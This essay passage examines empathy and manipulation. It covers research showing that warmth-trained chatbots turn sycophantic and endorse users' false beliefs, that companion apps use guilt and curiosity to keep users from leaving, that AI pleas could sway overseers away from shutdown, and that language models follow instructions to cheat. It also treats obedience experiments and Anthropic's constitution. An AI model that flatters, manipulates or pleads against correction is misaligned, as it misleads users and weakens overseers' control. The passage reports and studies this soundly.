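A chatbot can do harm with sympathetic words without enjoying anyone's distress. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether friendliness itself makes AI less reliable. (Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong.) They rewrote chatbots' replies from real conversations with people in warmer language, aiming to keep the content the same, and trained five language models on the results. They then asked the original and warm versions the same questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

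The original models got 4 to 35 per cent of answers wrong, depending on the task. The warm versions' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The gap was 11 points when the user also stated a false belief and 11.9 points when they expressed sadness. In one example, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model expresses sympathy and tells them they are right.

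A 2026 summary of the study by the Oxford Internet Institute gives the example of asking whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models reply that this is a hoax, but a warmer one might call coughing "an interesting response". Someone with chest pain who received that answer could lose valuable time.

Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether the extra training itself had damaged the models. The warm versions refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, and nearly all scored as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. The researchers also trained three of the models to give blunt, emotionally neutral replies. Those versions' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals', so the warmth itself probably caused the warm versions' extra errors. People often soften the truth or avoid contradicting a friend, and the researchers suspect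 that models learn this habit along with the friendly language.

Developers can also make a model warmer just by instructing it to be warm. An earlier version of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that such instructions had a weaker and less consistent effect on the two models tested, though errors still rose by as much as 14 points when users stated false beliefs. It also warns that bad actors could use empathetic AI to exploit vulnerable people.

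A warm model that agrees that the Earth is flat isn't necessarily manipulating anyone, because manipulators try to lead people into mistakes and these experiments don't show that the models were trying to do that. A company could more accurately be called manipulative if it knew that warmth made its chatbot endorse customers' mistakes and kept the warmth because customers liked it.

There is evidence that people like AI that flatters them. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* ("What is AI sycophancy?"), describes a Stanford study published in *Science* in March 2026. The researchers gave AI models about 2,000 stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In every story most commenters had blamed the writer, but the models took the writer's side 51 per cent of the time. In experiments with 2,405 people, one conversation with a flattering AI made participants surer that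 they were right and less willing to apologise or make peace. On one exploratory measure, the share who apologised or admitted fault fell from 75 to 50 per cent. Yet participants trusted the flattering AI more and were keener to use it again. Such a conversation may make the user feel better even when it leaves a friend without a deserved apology.

Ibrahim and colleagues' five models date from 2024, but the problem of agreeable AI has persisted. In research backed by UNESCO and University College London, all 15 models tested eventually gave up accurate answers about climate change when users challenged them, according to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* (2026). The models did this without any special training to make them warm.

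### Apps that make it hard to say goodbye

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer friendship or romance with an AI character. The apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so the companies behind them benefit when users stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) investigated how these apps respond when someone tries to leave.

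Many people say goodbye to chatbots, though they don't have to. In records from three chatbots, between 11.5 and 23.2 per cent of conversations included a farewell, and the share exceeded half in some of the longest conversations. The most engaged users are therefore especially likely to say they are leaving, which gives the app a chance to stop them.

De Freitas and colleagues had GPT-4o play the part of a user on six popular apps. In each of 1,200 conversations, it exchanged four pairs of messages with an AI character and then said goodbye. The apps answered 37 per cent of the farewells with one of six emotional tactics. Some replies appealed to guilt ("You're leaving already?"). Others appealed to curiosity, for instance by mentioning a selfie the character had taken and asking whether the user wanted to see it.

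The researchers then tested these tactics on 3,300 US adults in controlled chats. After people said goodbye, manipulative replies increased their activity by up to 14 times. Participants stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. Because the chats were part of an experiment, the results may not predict how someone would respond to a companion they had talked to every night for a year.

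The appeals to guilt fit the trickery view well. If an AI character can't be lonely, a user has no reason to feel guilty about leaving it, and a developer who designs it to plead presumably knows this. The selfie is a less clear case, since advertisers and television writers constantly use curiosity to hold people's attention.

None of this requires much understanding. Irving has to learn what Tonya in particular feels guilty about. De Freitas and colleagues detected farewells in their records with a list of 60 expressions, such as "gtg" and "ttyl", and an app could use a similar list to decide when to plead. It could then send the same plea to millions of people without understanding any of them, and some would stay.

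### Sympathy for the machine

An AI character's plea is more persuasive to someone who feels for the character. Such pleas could also sway empathetic people whose job is to correct an AI system or switch it off.

Small cues can strengthen people's feelings toward a machine. *The Illusion of Empathy?* (Cuadra, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which students trusted a robot tutor more, and felt more companionship with it, when it seemed vulnerable. In other research, people showed more empathy for a robot when it came with a story. Changing a system that people have grown attached to can upset them. De Freitas and colleagues note that users described reactions resembling grief when Replika removed its erotic role-play feature.

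These findings do not show how many overseers would leave a dangerous system running because it begged them to. Someone who restarts twenty systems a week might soon stop noticing such pleas. But in some jobs even a short hesitation could do harm, such as a ten-second delay when the AI is controlling a patient's infusion pump.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, warns in *We mustn't let AI hack our empathy circuits* (2026) that the manipulation of empathy by AI could spread through society. He describes Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post about their poor memories and what happens when their servers shut down. He thinks these systems have no inner life but learned to describe one from human writing. Developers add to the illusion with emotional language, long-term memory and empathetic personalities. He expects many people to feel compelled to help when such systems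 produce believable statements about suffering, and he fears a bitter political split over the rights of machines. He wants laws and industry norms to prevent this, and says AI agents should have "no more rights or freedoms than my laptop".

Suleyman acknowledges that some AI researchers take AI welfare very seriously. They don't need to be certain that any system can suffer to be concerned. People reasonably avoid hurting animals that may or may not feel pain, because being wrong would be terrible for the animal and being careful often takes little effort. If there were even a small chance that an AI system could suffer, the same reasoning would support avoiding needless cruelty to it. How much precaution is justified depends on how likely suffering is and how burdensome the precaution would be, and people disagree about both.

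Suleyman has good reason to distrust an AI's descriptions of its own suffering, since a system trained on human writing might produce them whether or not it felt anything. But he wants developers to stop AI systems from claiming to suffer, which would make the evidence worse. If they succeeded, a system that could suffer would give users no more sign of it than one that couldn't.

The two views conflict more over rights than over emergencies. An overseer can pause a system that is harming people and consider its welfare afterwards, because the developer can usually keep the program's files and restart it. Setting this policy in advance would also spare overseers from judging a system's plea while people are in danger. Permanently deleting a system would be a harder choice for anyone who thinks it might have interests.

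In *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT*, Currie (2026) argues that feeling for a chatbot isn't empathy. Currie considers three standard accounts of empathy: sharing or responding to another's emotions, understanding what they value in the way they value it, and understanding what they think. All three require the other to have a point of view. According to Currie, ChatGPT has none, because it has no emotions, needs or values of its own, and no beliefs or desires of the usual kind. It can put "love" and "care" in the same sentence because the words are related, but it doesn't prefer being loved to being sad.

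The argument depends on these claims about ChatGPT, specifically GPT-4o, the version Currie discusses. It would not apply to a future system that had feelings or interests. Currie cites the philosophers Jeff Sebo and Robert Long on the special moral treatment such a system would deserve, and thinks it would also call for our empathy.

Fictional characters are a difficulty for Currie. Readers empathise with them even though they don't exist, and Currie allows for this because readers can imagine what the characters want. Users can also imagine what an AI companion wants, especially if a company has given it a name, a history and a fear of being alone. Currie might reply that these users are empathising with a character and not with ChatGPT.

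Even if Currie is right, the danger remains, because someone who feels sorry for a chatbot may act on that feeling whether or not it counts as empathy. If there is nobody to feel sorry for, it is easier to see why the companion apps' pleas are manipulative.

In *Processed Empathy*, O'Driscoll and Dechant argue that human care is limited, so care given to a machine is care that a living being doesn't get. This is plausible for someone who cancels dinner with a friend to comfort a chatbot, but less so for someone who would otherwise have watched television. O'Driscoll and Dechant don't measure how often either happens. They accept that AI companions can relieve loneliness for a while and might give people a safe way to practise conversation.

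### Whether understanding people helps to protect them

Defenders of empathy can reply that the skills a manipulator uses also help against manipulation. Suppose a social worker visits an elderly woman whose son wants her to sign over control of her money. The social worker may notice that the woman glances at him before each answer, or that she becomes frightened when he mentions nursing homes. Somebody who couldn't read her feelings would think she simply agreed with her son.

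De Freitas and colleagues' last experiment offers some support for this reply. People who received manipulative farewells were more likely to see them as manipulative, to want to stop using the app and to criticise it to others. They reacted worst to needy or coercive messages. So people can often recognise crude manipulation, and it may eventually drive them away, but the same tactics kept them chatting in the short term. The experiment doesn't show that people who are better at understanding others recognise manipulation sooner.

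Cuadra and colleagues found that chatbots displayed empathy well but, unlike people, did poorly at interpreting a user's experience and asking about it. People often discover by asking that a relative is applying pressure. However, those chatbots are now old, and the study did not test whether anyone could detect manipulation. Heym tells Sutton that it can be good to listen to your intuition about people who make you uneasy. This is sensible advice, but her study did not test whether such intuitions are accurate.

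The evidence that empathy slightly restrains the people who have it is therefore stronger than the evidence that it helps them catch others. Breithaupt's account of conflict also gives a reason to expect mistakes. He argues that bystanders often take a side within moments, then imagine the situation from that side and begin to share its feelings, which makes the other side seem worse. They may end up supporting whoever is best at attracting empathy, and he thinks this can happen to jurors too. In the case of the mother and son, the son may attract more empathy if he cries when he describes how tired he is, while she is irritable and confused.

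The social worker can reduce this risk by talking to the mother alone before hearing the son's story. She can also ask what has happened to the money so far and check the answer against the bank statements.

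## What happens to empathy under orders

The social worker may see through the son and feel for his mother, and then her manager may order her to close the case. Orders like this threaten the empathy argument's fourth premise, which is about keeping and using empathy at work. The social worker might stop feeling much for the mother, or she might feel as much as ever and close the case anyway. Psychologists have studied both possibilities, mostly by telling volunteers to give other people electric shocks.

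### Milgram's shock machine

In the early 1960s the American psychologist Stanley Milgram recruited members of the public for what he said was research on learning. Each volunteer acted as a "teacher" and had to shock a "learner" for every wrong answer. According to *milgram study*, a page from the textbook publisher Macmillan, the switches were labelled from 15 to 450 volts, and each mistake raised the level by 15. The learner was an actor who received no shocks, but he protested and screamed as the voltage rose, while an experimenter told the teacher to carry on. In the best-known version, 63 per cent of the teachers continued to 450 volts.

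Milgram then moved the learner closer. Miller (2014) gives the share of teachers who defied the experimenter in four versions.

| Where the learner was | Teachers who refused to finish |
|---|---|
| In another room, with no cries to hear | 34% |
| In another room, with his protests audible | 37.5% |
| In the same room | 60% |
| In the same room, with the teacher holding his hand on the shock plate | 70% |

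We would expect this pattern if empathy restrained people. But hearing the screams alone raised the refusal rate by only 3.5 percentage points, while being in the room with the man raised it by another 22.5. Even in the last version, three in ten teachers held down the man's hand while he begged them to stop.

But closeness changes other things too. A teacher in the same room as the learner can't pretend that the machine might be broken, and the learner can look back at him. In the last version, the teacher also had to use force, which makes it harder to see himself as only working a switch. The table shows that distance from a victim makes obedience easier. Empathy is probably part of the reason, but Milgram didn't measure how much.

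Researchers at SWPS University re-examined Milgram's results and found that obedience rose when the experimenter was physically close and fell when the learner was close (Medical Xpress, *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience*, 2024). A reviewer who knows an applicant only as a file, and whose manager sits at the next desk, works under both of the conditions that favored obedience.

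Critics have attacked Milgram's experiments for decades, partly because he lied to his volunteers and put them under great stress. The more relevant objection here is that the volunteers may not have believed him. The neuroscientist Emilie Caspar reviews this dispute in *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* (2021). Recent work on the volunteers' own reports found no strong evidence that they thought the shocks were real. Defenders reply that film of the sessions shows people trembling, which would be unlikely if they thought the shocks were fake. But in a later experiment, people showed physical signs of stress while shocking a virtual reality character they knew was a computer animation, so the trembling can't establish what Milgram's volunteers believed.

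Others accept that the volunteers believed him but dispute the word "obedience". The "engaged followership" view is that people carried on because they were glad to contribute to science and trusted the scientist to know what he was doing. Caspar objects that a wish to help science should have produced the same result in every version, but refusals rose when the learner was nearby or the experimenter left the room. The objection isn't decisive, since someone can want to help science and still stop when the person being hurt is sitting beside him. The two explanations are about equally discouraging for anyone who hopes to rely on empathy, because a caseworker who stops an old man's care out of belief in the programme harms him as much as one who does it out of fear of her boss.

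### Nice people in a game show

In *Personality predicts obedience in a Milgram Paradigm*, Laurent Bègue and colleagues (2015) found that more agreeable and more conscientious contestants had been willing to give stronger shocks in a version of Milgram's experiment disguised as a television game show. If empathy protects people from harmful orders, we would expect the opposite, with kind people refusing more often. The personality scores came from a questionnaire that interviewers gave to 66 of the contestants by telephone eight months after the show, presenting the call as an opinion poll.

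The result seems perverse because psychologists measure agreeableness with words such as "warm", "kind" and "sympathetic". But agreeable contestants may have been trying to please the host. They could hear one person suffering out of sight, and could see the host standing a few feet away, who would be embarrassed if the show stopped. Someone who hates to let people down may well keep going to spare the host that embarrassment.

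The study is small, and agreeableness differs from compassion because it also includes being cooperative. Caspar lists empathic concern among the traits that may make people more likely to *disobey*, but warns that most of this research relies on questionnaires and cover stories. The same person could feel concern for the victim that pushes her to disobey and a wish to be helpful that pushes her to obey. But an agency that picks reviewers for their pleasant manner at interview may be picking the people least likely to refuse its requests.

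### Real shocks for five cents

Caspar designed an experiment that didn't require participants to believe a cover story. Two volunteers arrive together and take turns as "agent" and "victim". The experimenter attaches electrodes to the victim's hand and raises the current in small steps until it is mildly painful. The agent then sits in another room and watches the hand on live video. In each round, the agent presses a button marked "shock" or one marked "no shock". A shock makes the hand visibly twitch, and in most versions it earns the agent €0.05.

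The main comparison is between a free condition, in which the agents decide for themselves whether to give a shock, and an ordered condition, in which a voice in their headphones tells them. The money, the victim and the strength of the shock stay the same, so any difference in how agents respond to the twitch should come from the order.

The researchers measure that response by recording brain activity. When people watch someone else in pain, parts of the brain that are active during their own pain become active too, especially the anterior insula and the anterior cingulate cortex. Researchers treat this as a sign of affective empathy, but it is an indirect one, because these regions have many other functions and a brain scan can't show whether somebody cares about the person in pain.

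In *Obeying orders reduces vicarious brain activation towards victims' pain* (2020), Caspar and three colleagues found that the agents rated shocks as less painful when following orders, even though they knew the shocks were equally strong in both conditions. Activity in brain regions that respond to other people's pain was also lower. The agents felt less responsible, and a pattern of brain activity associated with guilt was weaker. The researchers suggest that people respond less to others' pain when they feel less responsible for it.

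This finding is more troubling for the empathy argument than Milgram's results. Milgram showed that people often obey despite what they feel. Here the order seems to have weakened the feeling itself, so an institution that gives a harmful order may also weaken the empathy that was supposed to prevent the harm. However, the agents still responded to the twitching hand, only less strongly. The pain was also slight and the victim had agreed to it, so the study doesn't show how much an order would weaken empathy for someone who is seriously harmed without consent.

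### Giving the order and passing it on

Few people in an organisation both decide on a harm and carry it out. In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022) moved volunteers up the chain of command. Sometimes the volunteers were commanders, who decided whether another person should press the shock button. At other times they were go-betweens, who passed the experimenter's order on to the person at the button. In a third arrangement, they commanded a simple mechanical robot that pressed whichever button they chose.

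In the first experiment, 38 volunteers provided usable choices. As commanders, they ordered a shock in about 41 per cent of the rounds. As go-betweens, they passed on about 82 per cent of the orders to shock. The victims received nearly the same number of shocks either way, because half of the experimenter's orders were *not* to give one. But an order to hurt someone made people much less likely to hold back, and among the rounds with orders, those are the only ones where a safeguard is needed.

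Volunteers did this in a brain scanner, and the researchers found no reliable difference between the three positions. They concluded that commanders and go-betweens both respond less to pain than the person who presses the button by comparing these scans with scans of different volunteers from the 2020 study. The comparison used a pattern of activity across the whole brain that other researchers had derived from people looking at pictures of body parts in pain. The evidence is stronger for go-betweens, who showed this pattern more weakly than people who had freely pressed the button themselves. Commanders also showed it more weakly, but that difference could have been due to chance, although some individual regions linked to empathy and social perception were more active in the free button-pressers. Only 23 of the new volunteers had usable scans for this comparison, partly because a dozen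 had given too few shocks to analyse, so it leaves out some of the gentlest people in the experiment.

What people said about responsibility was much clearer. Asked how responsible they felt, commanders averaged about 81 per cent and go-betweens about 56.

The robot made a difference in the second experiment, which recorded electrical activity from the scalp. One brain signal that rises when people see a painful shock was about two-thirds larger in commanders when a robot carried out their order than when a person did. Commanders also felt more responsible with the robot (86 per cent, against 76 with a person). The researchers explain the difference by saying that people can shift some of the blame onto a human subordinate, but hardly onto a machine that presses buttons.

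Commanders ordered practically the same number of shocks through the robot as through the person (22.6 and 22.5 out of 60), so a commander can apparently be more affected by a victim's pain without causing less of it. The signal that clearly differed between the robot and the human subordinate was not linked to ordering fewer shocks. Volunteers with larger responses in slightly later signals did order fewer.

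The robot was also very different from a modern AI system. It gave no reasons and made no recommendations, so no one could shift blame onto it. An official who approves an AI system's advice can say that the system recommended it.

In these experiments, a shocked hand twitches and an unshocked one doesn't, so the brain might be responding to movement rather than pain. The researchers tested this in a third experiment, in which every round produced a visible twitch but only some of the shocks hurt. The signals were still larger for the painful ones.

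### People who refuse

In Caspar's early work, only 27 of about 800 volunteers disobeyed orders, and only 21 of those did so to spare the victim. The other six either did the opposite of whatever they were told or gave shocks when Caspar had told them not to. Prosocial disobedience, researchers' term for refusing an order because obeying would hurt someone, was therefore too rare to study.

Tricoche, Rovai and Caspar (2024), in *When the brain says "No!"*, tried to produce more refusals. They put volunteers in a scanner at a Brussels hospital and ordered them to give a shock in 80 of every 120 rounds. Nobody refused in the pilot studies, and the volunteers explained afterwards that they hadn't dared to disobey in an experiment at a hospital. The researchers then added a few sentences to the instructions, ending with "I cannot force you to do anything, ultimately it is your decision."

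After that, nearly all of the 56 participants refused at least once. About a quarter refused more than 90 per cent of the orders to give a shock, and about 30 per cent refused fewer than one in ten. Five people gave shocks in most of the rounds when the experimenter had told them not to. Volunteers who did this tended to say they wanted the money or were bored.

The pilot volunteers presumably had about as much empathy as the later participants, but they didn't believe they were allowed to act on it. The comparison is rough because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to hear the extra sentences, but going from no refusals to almost universal refusal is a large change for a short speech. The result is also a problem for anyone who expects hospital staff to be a check on hospital systems, because being in the building seems to have discouraged refusal.

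The study also contains the best evidence that empathy can still protect against harm under orders. Participants whose brains responded more strongly to the victim's twitching hand when they obeyed an order to give a shock also refused more often over the whole session. The stronger response was in areas involved in empathy, guilt and working out what others are thinking. If orders dull people's response to others' pain, they may not do so in these participants.

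There are several reasons not to rely on this too heavily. The strongest links were with areas towards the back of the brain involved in moral judgement and taking another's point of view. For the anterior insula, the region most closely tied to sharing someone's pain, the link was too weak to rule out chance. Participants who rated the shocks as more painful, or who said afterwards that they had felt worse about giving them, did not refuse more. But many of those who refused said they had moral reasons. Refusal therefore seems to reflect cognitive empathy and principle at least as much as shared feeling.

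The link is also only a correlation. Caring about the victim may lead people to refuse, but people who have decided to refuse whenever they can may also pay more attention to the victim when they do obey. The researchers found no sign that a strong response in one round came before a refusal in the next, which would have suggested that the response led to the refusal. But they had few suitable rounds, since most participants settled on a policy and kept to it.

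Tricoche and colleagues cite one experiment in which other researchers passed a weak current through the scalp to reduce activity in the right temporoparietal junction, an area that helps people take someone else's perspective. Volunteers were then quicker to obey orders to harm a computer-generated figure than volunteers who had received a sham treatment. This is evidence of a causal effect, but only on the speed of obedience, and the victim wasn't real.

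The 2024 study also misled participants about the victim. She was a colleague of the researchers, who secretly lowered her shocks until they no longer hurt. Caspar's earlier design was meant to remove doubt about whether participants believed they were hurting someone. Lowering the shocks spared the victim pain, but it brings that doubt back.

### Officers in training

Students have little practice at taking orders. Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, repeated the experiment with 53 officer cadets from Belgium's Royal Military Academy and compared them with the 56 civilians from the year before. Like the civilians, the cadets were told that nobody could force them to obey.

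Every cadet refused at least one order to give a shock, but overall the cadets refused less often than the civilians. Six cadets refused more than 90 per cent of the time, compared with 14 civilians. But no cadet repeatedly shocked the victim against orders, as five civilians had. Military training, or the kind of person who chooses it, seems to be associated with less disobedience of both kinds, and whether that makes people safer depends on who is giving the orders.

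Cadets who refused more often reported more guilt and sadness about the shocks they had given, and thought those shocks were more painful. These links were stronger among cadets than among civilians. The researchers suggest that civilians can refuse on principle, while cadets need an additional emotional push to overcome the habit of obeying. If so, affective empathy matters most where obedience is strongest, which is a better argument for it than any in the civilian data.

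A difference in payment between the groups complicates this. Cadets may not earn extra money during working hours, so their five cents per shock went to a charity or other organisation of their choice. A cadet who refused therefore took a little money from a good cause, rather than giving up their own as a civilian would. That might explain some of the cadets' obedience, and also why it took strong feelings about the victim to outweigh the order. The cadets also answered the questions about guilt after the experiment, when they already knew what they had done. The orders came from a researcher, who couldn't damage a cadet's career.

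### The same empathy, ten times the refusals

The most instructive of these experiments took place in Rwanda and Belgium. In *On the cognitive mechanisms supporting prosocial disobedience in a post-genocidal context*, Caspar, Gishoma and Magalhaes de Saldanha da Gama (2022) recruited 144 young people from Rwandan families, born after the 1994 genocide. Half lived in each country. They took turns as agent and victim, with real shocks.

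The original study found that people with a stronger brain response to the victim's pain refused more orders to cause it. Tricoche and colleagues misstate this result in one sentence of their 2024 paper, where they write that people whose response to pain was weaker under orders disobeyed more, but they report it correctly elsewhere in the paper.

Participants tested in Belgium refused 36.3 per cent of the orders to give a shock, while those tested in Rwanda refused 3.7 per cent. Yet the two groups hardly differed in how their brains responded to another person's pain. One of the signals was larger in the Belgian group in one part of the session, and the other comparisons were inconclusive. The groups also did not differ in how responsible they said they felt. The tenfold difference in refusals therefore probably did not come from an equally large difference in empathy.

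The groups did differ in their relationship to authority. Those tested in Rwanda scored higher on questionnaires about submission to authority and respect for it. They also showed a stronger brain rhythm associated with attention just after they heard an order, and people with a stronger rhythm refused less. Just before obeying an order to give a shock, the group tested in Belgium showed more of a similar rhythm than the group tested in Rwanda. In that context, the rhythm suggests inner conflict.

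The comparison has several flaws. Of the 72 participants in Rwanda, 68 were men, because many women's braided hair didn't fit under the recording cap. The experimenter was a white woman in both countries, which may have meant something different in each. Only ten people in the Rwandan group ever disobeyed in order to spare the victim, so the researchers had to pool the groups to look for links between brain responses and refusals. They also measured the key response to pain at the end of the session, after people had obeyed or refused. They warn against drawing conclusions about the genocide from a study of mild shocks.

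Even in the pooled data, other factors were better predictors than empathy. In an analysis of all the main factors together, feeling responsible and feeling conflicted before acting each had about twice the weight of the response to the victim's pain, and a low submissiveness score also had more weight than that response. One of the three versions of the task explicitly told participants that they were free to decide, but this made no reliable difference in this study. The speech that worked so well in the Brussels hospital may work only on people who were already inclined to take up its offer.

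In three sets of volunteers, people who responded strongly to others' suffering seemed more likely to refuse to cause it. But refusals ranged from none to more than a third, depending on where people were, what they had heard about their freedom to refuse, and how they saw authority. An organisation that wants its staff to refuse harmful orders would do better to work on these factors than to look for staff with more empathy.

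### When the subordinate is a machine

These findings don't show that people are worse than machines at refusing orders. A computer programmed to give shocks on command will give all 80. The argument for empathy requires only that people be better at refusing than machines, and in one recent test they were.

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis et al., 2025, *Nature*) describes experiments in which people instructed either humans or large language models to do tasks where cheating paid. In one task, the agent reported the results of die rolls, and higher numbers earned more money. The models were far more likely than the human agents to follow instructions to cheat as much as possible. Warnings written for the particular task reduced the models' cheating but usually didn't eliminate it.

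Empathy probably doesn't explain much of the human refusals, because the task gave people little to empathize with. Reporting a three as a six causes no visible suffering and costs only the research budget money. The people who refused more likely thought that lying was wrong, worried about being caught, or didn't want to lie for a stranger. These are human reasons, and valuable ones, but a person with little feeling for others could have all of them.

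A better test of empathy would vary the victim. Researchers could order people and models to take money from a research fund, then from an anonymous stranger, and then from a woman whose letter about her rent they had just read. If empathy makes people refuse, they should refuse more often in each successive case, as they did when Milgram moved the learner into the room. A model might refuse all three orders equally often, or none of them.

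The effect of the warnings also shows that a system can refuse without anything like compassion. Developers already train models to turn down many harmful requests. A model can refuse without seeing a hand twitch and without a supervisor leaving the room, but whether it does depends on what the developer trained it to recognise and how the user words the request. The models in the study are no longer the newest, so its figures may not describe the ones people use today.

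### Many hands

Even with such low refusal rates, there is an argument for human subordinates. Large abuses of power have always needed many people's cooperation, and any of them might refuse. A ruler needs soldiers to fire on a crowd and officials to miscount votes. If AI systems could do their work, a small group could commit the same abuses without anyone else's cooperation.

Rare refusals can add up. Suppose that a plan needs *n* people, that each refuses with probability *p* independently of the others, and that one refusal is enough to stop it. Then

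P(stopped) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

In Caspar's early experiments, 21 of 800 volunteers refused in order to spare the victim, so *p* was about 0.026. At that rate, requiring one person to sign a form offers very little protection. The formula gives a 74 per cent chance that at least one person refuses in a group of 50, and 93 per cent in a group of 100. These figures are only an illustration, because refusing to give a stranger a mild shock is very different from refusing to join a massacre, and which is harder depends on the person and the penalty.

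These assumptions are generous. Real organisations replace people who refuse, and then one refusal stops nothing. People also influence each other. Caspar notes that a supporting group makes disobedience more likely, so refusals may cluster, and so may obedience. Nor does everyone's conscience prevent harm, as Arkin shows in his reply about soldiers who kill out of fear or revenge. Still, unlike the case for a lone caring overseer, this argument works without most people being brave, as long as they differ in how readily they obey. People in the Brussels scanner did differ, ranging from total obedience to near-total refusal.

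Copies of an AI model differ much less than people do. If one copy in a hundred accepts an order, the other 99 will probably accept the same order when it is worded the same way, so the hundred copies act more like one person than a hundred. But if a model reliably refuses a certain kind of order, all its copies will refuse it at once, which no army has ever done.

Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, addresses this worry in the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026 and uses in training. The constitution observes that illegitimate grabs for power have historically needed many people's help, and that replacing those people with AI could remove an important check. It therefore asks Claude to think of itself as one of those many hands, and to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. To judge legitimacy, Claude is supposed to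 consider factors such as whether the power comes from a fair process or from fraud and coercion, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold it to account, and whether the people involved are acting openly. Helping with the most extreme attempts to seize control is on a short list of things Claude must never do.

For Claude, the document replaces the soldier's pity for the crowd with a judgement about legitimacy. This is an improvement in one respect, because the test is the same whether the victims are near or far, likeable or not. But the judgement can be hard. A soldier who sees unarmed people in front of him knows most of what he needs to know, and Milgram's volunteers knew what the switch was for. A model asked to reorganise a voter database may not be able to distinguish tidying a register from stealing an election, especially if somebody has split the job into many harmless-looking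 pieces.

The constitution also limits how Claude may resist. It can object and decline to take part, like a conscientious objector, but it shouldn't deceive or sabotage its legitimate overseers. Anthropic's reason is that training may have given a model flawed values without anyone noticing, and a model that fights its overseers whenever it is confident would be dangerous if it were mistaken. The drawback is that, as when an official resigns, someone else may then do the job Claude refused.

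Publishing such a document doesn't show how well a model follows it, which has to be tested. No wording can stop a company from removing a refusal it has trained into a model. A government that wants obedient systems can also train its own or use one from a developer who never included the refusal. Armies have tried for centuries to train soldiers out of refusing orders, but they have never succeeded with all of them.

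## How caring roles can make people complicit

A ruler who wants soldiers to fire on a crowd also relies on people who never receive the order, such as those who calm the soldiers down afterwards. Suppose, on a smaller scale, that a nursing home manager tells his staff to sedate the residents every evening so that he can run the night shift with two fewer people. He feels awful about it. His wife knows and thinks it is wrong, but when he comes home she makes dinner, lets him talk, and tells him he is doing his best in an impossible job. Her comfort helps him face going back the next morning.

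She may be complicit even though she has not sedated anyone. Complicity means sharing responsibility for someone else's wrong by helping, supporting or covering for them. How much responsibility she shares depends on what she knows, what her comfort contributes to the wrong and what else she could do. If she thought the residents were just sleeping well, few people would blame her. If she comforted her husband but also told him every week to stop, people would blame her less than if she said nothing.

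People can be complicit without affecting the outcome. A lookout at a burglary shares the blame even if nobody walks past, and the wife may be complicit even if her husband would have gone back to work without her support. She feels for the residents as well as for her husband, but he is the one she sees at home. Her empathy does not safeguard the residents, because it changes nothing for them.

Carers can become complicit partly because people tend to favour whoever is closest to them. The philosopher Sandra Bartky argues in *Feeding Egos and Tending Wounds* (1990) that looking after someone can also change what the carer believes.

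### How support changes the person who gives it

Bartky wrote about the emotional support women give men, which she divided into feeding egos (assuring a man that he and his projects matter) and tending wounds (comforting him when he is hurt). Other feminists had complained that women give much more of this support than they get back. Bartky agreed, but thought the exchange also harmed women in a less obvious way.

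Bartky's argument starts from the idea that to comfort someone properly, you usually have to see things from his point of view. She quotes Nel Noddings, a philosopher of care, who describes the carer as "engrossed" in the other person and stepping out of her own frame of reference. The manager's wife has to take in his account of the day, in which head office has cut his budget, the inspectors are unreasonable and the night staff keep resigning.

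A caregiver may doubt some of what the man she supports believes, but if she doubts him all the time, her support will suffer. Hiding her doubts will make her feel distant and false, and if she voices them, he will probably think her disloyal. The easiest solution is to doubt him less. Bartky calls the resulting tilt towards the other person's beliefs an "epistemic lean" and thinks it is part of any caregiver's job.

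When the wife accepts his beliefs, she also takes on his values, because his story about a bad day includes judgements about what matters and who is to blame. Once she accepts that the real problem is the budget, sedating the residents starts to seem sad but necessary. Bartky calls this an "ethical lean", and fears that it "may rob the caregiver herself of a place to stand". Forgiveness is a virtue in a carer, but here it can lead to moral blindness or complicity.

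The man's suffering makes the woman comforting him lean further toward his point of view. She sees his exhaustion directly but knows of his power over other people only in the abstract. Bartky adds that healing him can make her feel powerful, though it gives her no power over what he does.

The weakest step in Bartky's argument is the claim that constant doubt ruins support. She points out that therapists learn to be suspicious of what clients tell them, and that a good mother corrects her child. She answers that a wife's role is different, because society judges a wife by her loyalty more than by her husband's morals, and he wants her approval, not her moral instruction. This is plausible, but it suggests that carers' tendency to adopt the other person's views comes less from caring than from what happens to carers who disagree. Bartky also reasons from examples, the most extreme being the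 wife of a death camp commandant, and has no measurements of how far carers' beliefs shift.

### The question Gitta Sereny asked

Teresa Stangl was a devout Catholic who opposed Nazism. Her husband ran Treblinka, a camp in occupied Poland where the Nazis gassed Jews. Bartky writes that Teresa was appalled by what she knew of his work but kept a home for him to come back to whenever he could. Bartky thinks few people would go so far, but she suspects many have kept quiet about their principles because supporting someone seemed more important.

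Stangl is an example of complicity, but not a clear example of the ethical lean, in which a carer adopts the other person's values. In Bartky's account, she never came to share her husband's values. Bartky considers the lean more corrosive because the carer no longer feels any conflict.

Decades later, the writer Gitta Sereny interviewed Stangl in Brazil for her book *Into That Darkness*. Knittel's *Stand by Your Man* describes the end of their last conversation. Sereny asked what would have happened if Stangl had told her husband to choose between Treblinka and her. Stangl answered, haltingly, that he would have chosen her. That night Stangl wrote a letter retracting her answer and insisting he would never have destroyed himself or the family. When Sereny telephoned about the letter, Stangl cried and said she didn't know which answer she wanted in the book. Sereny printed both answers and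 said she believed the first.

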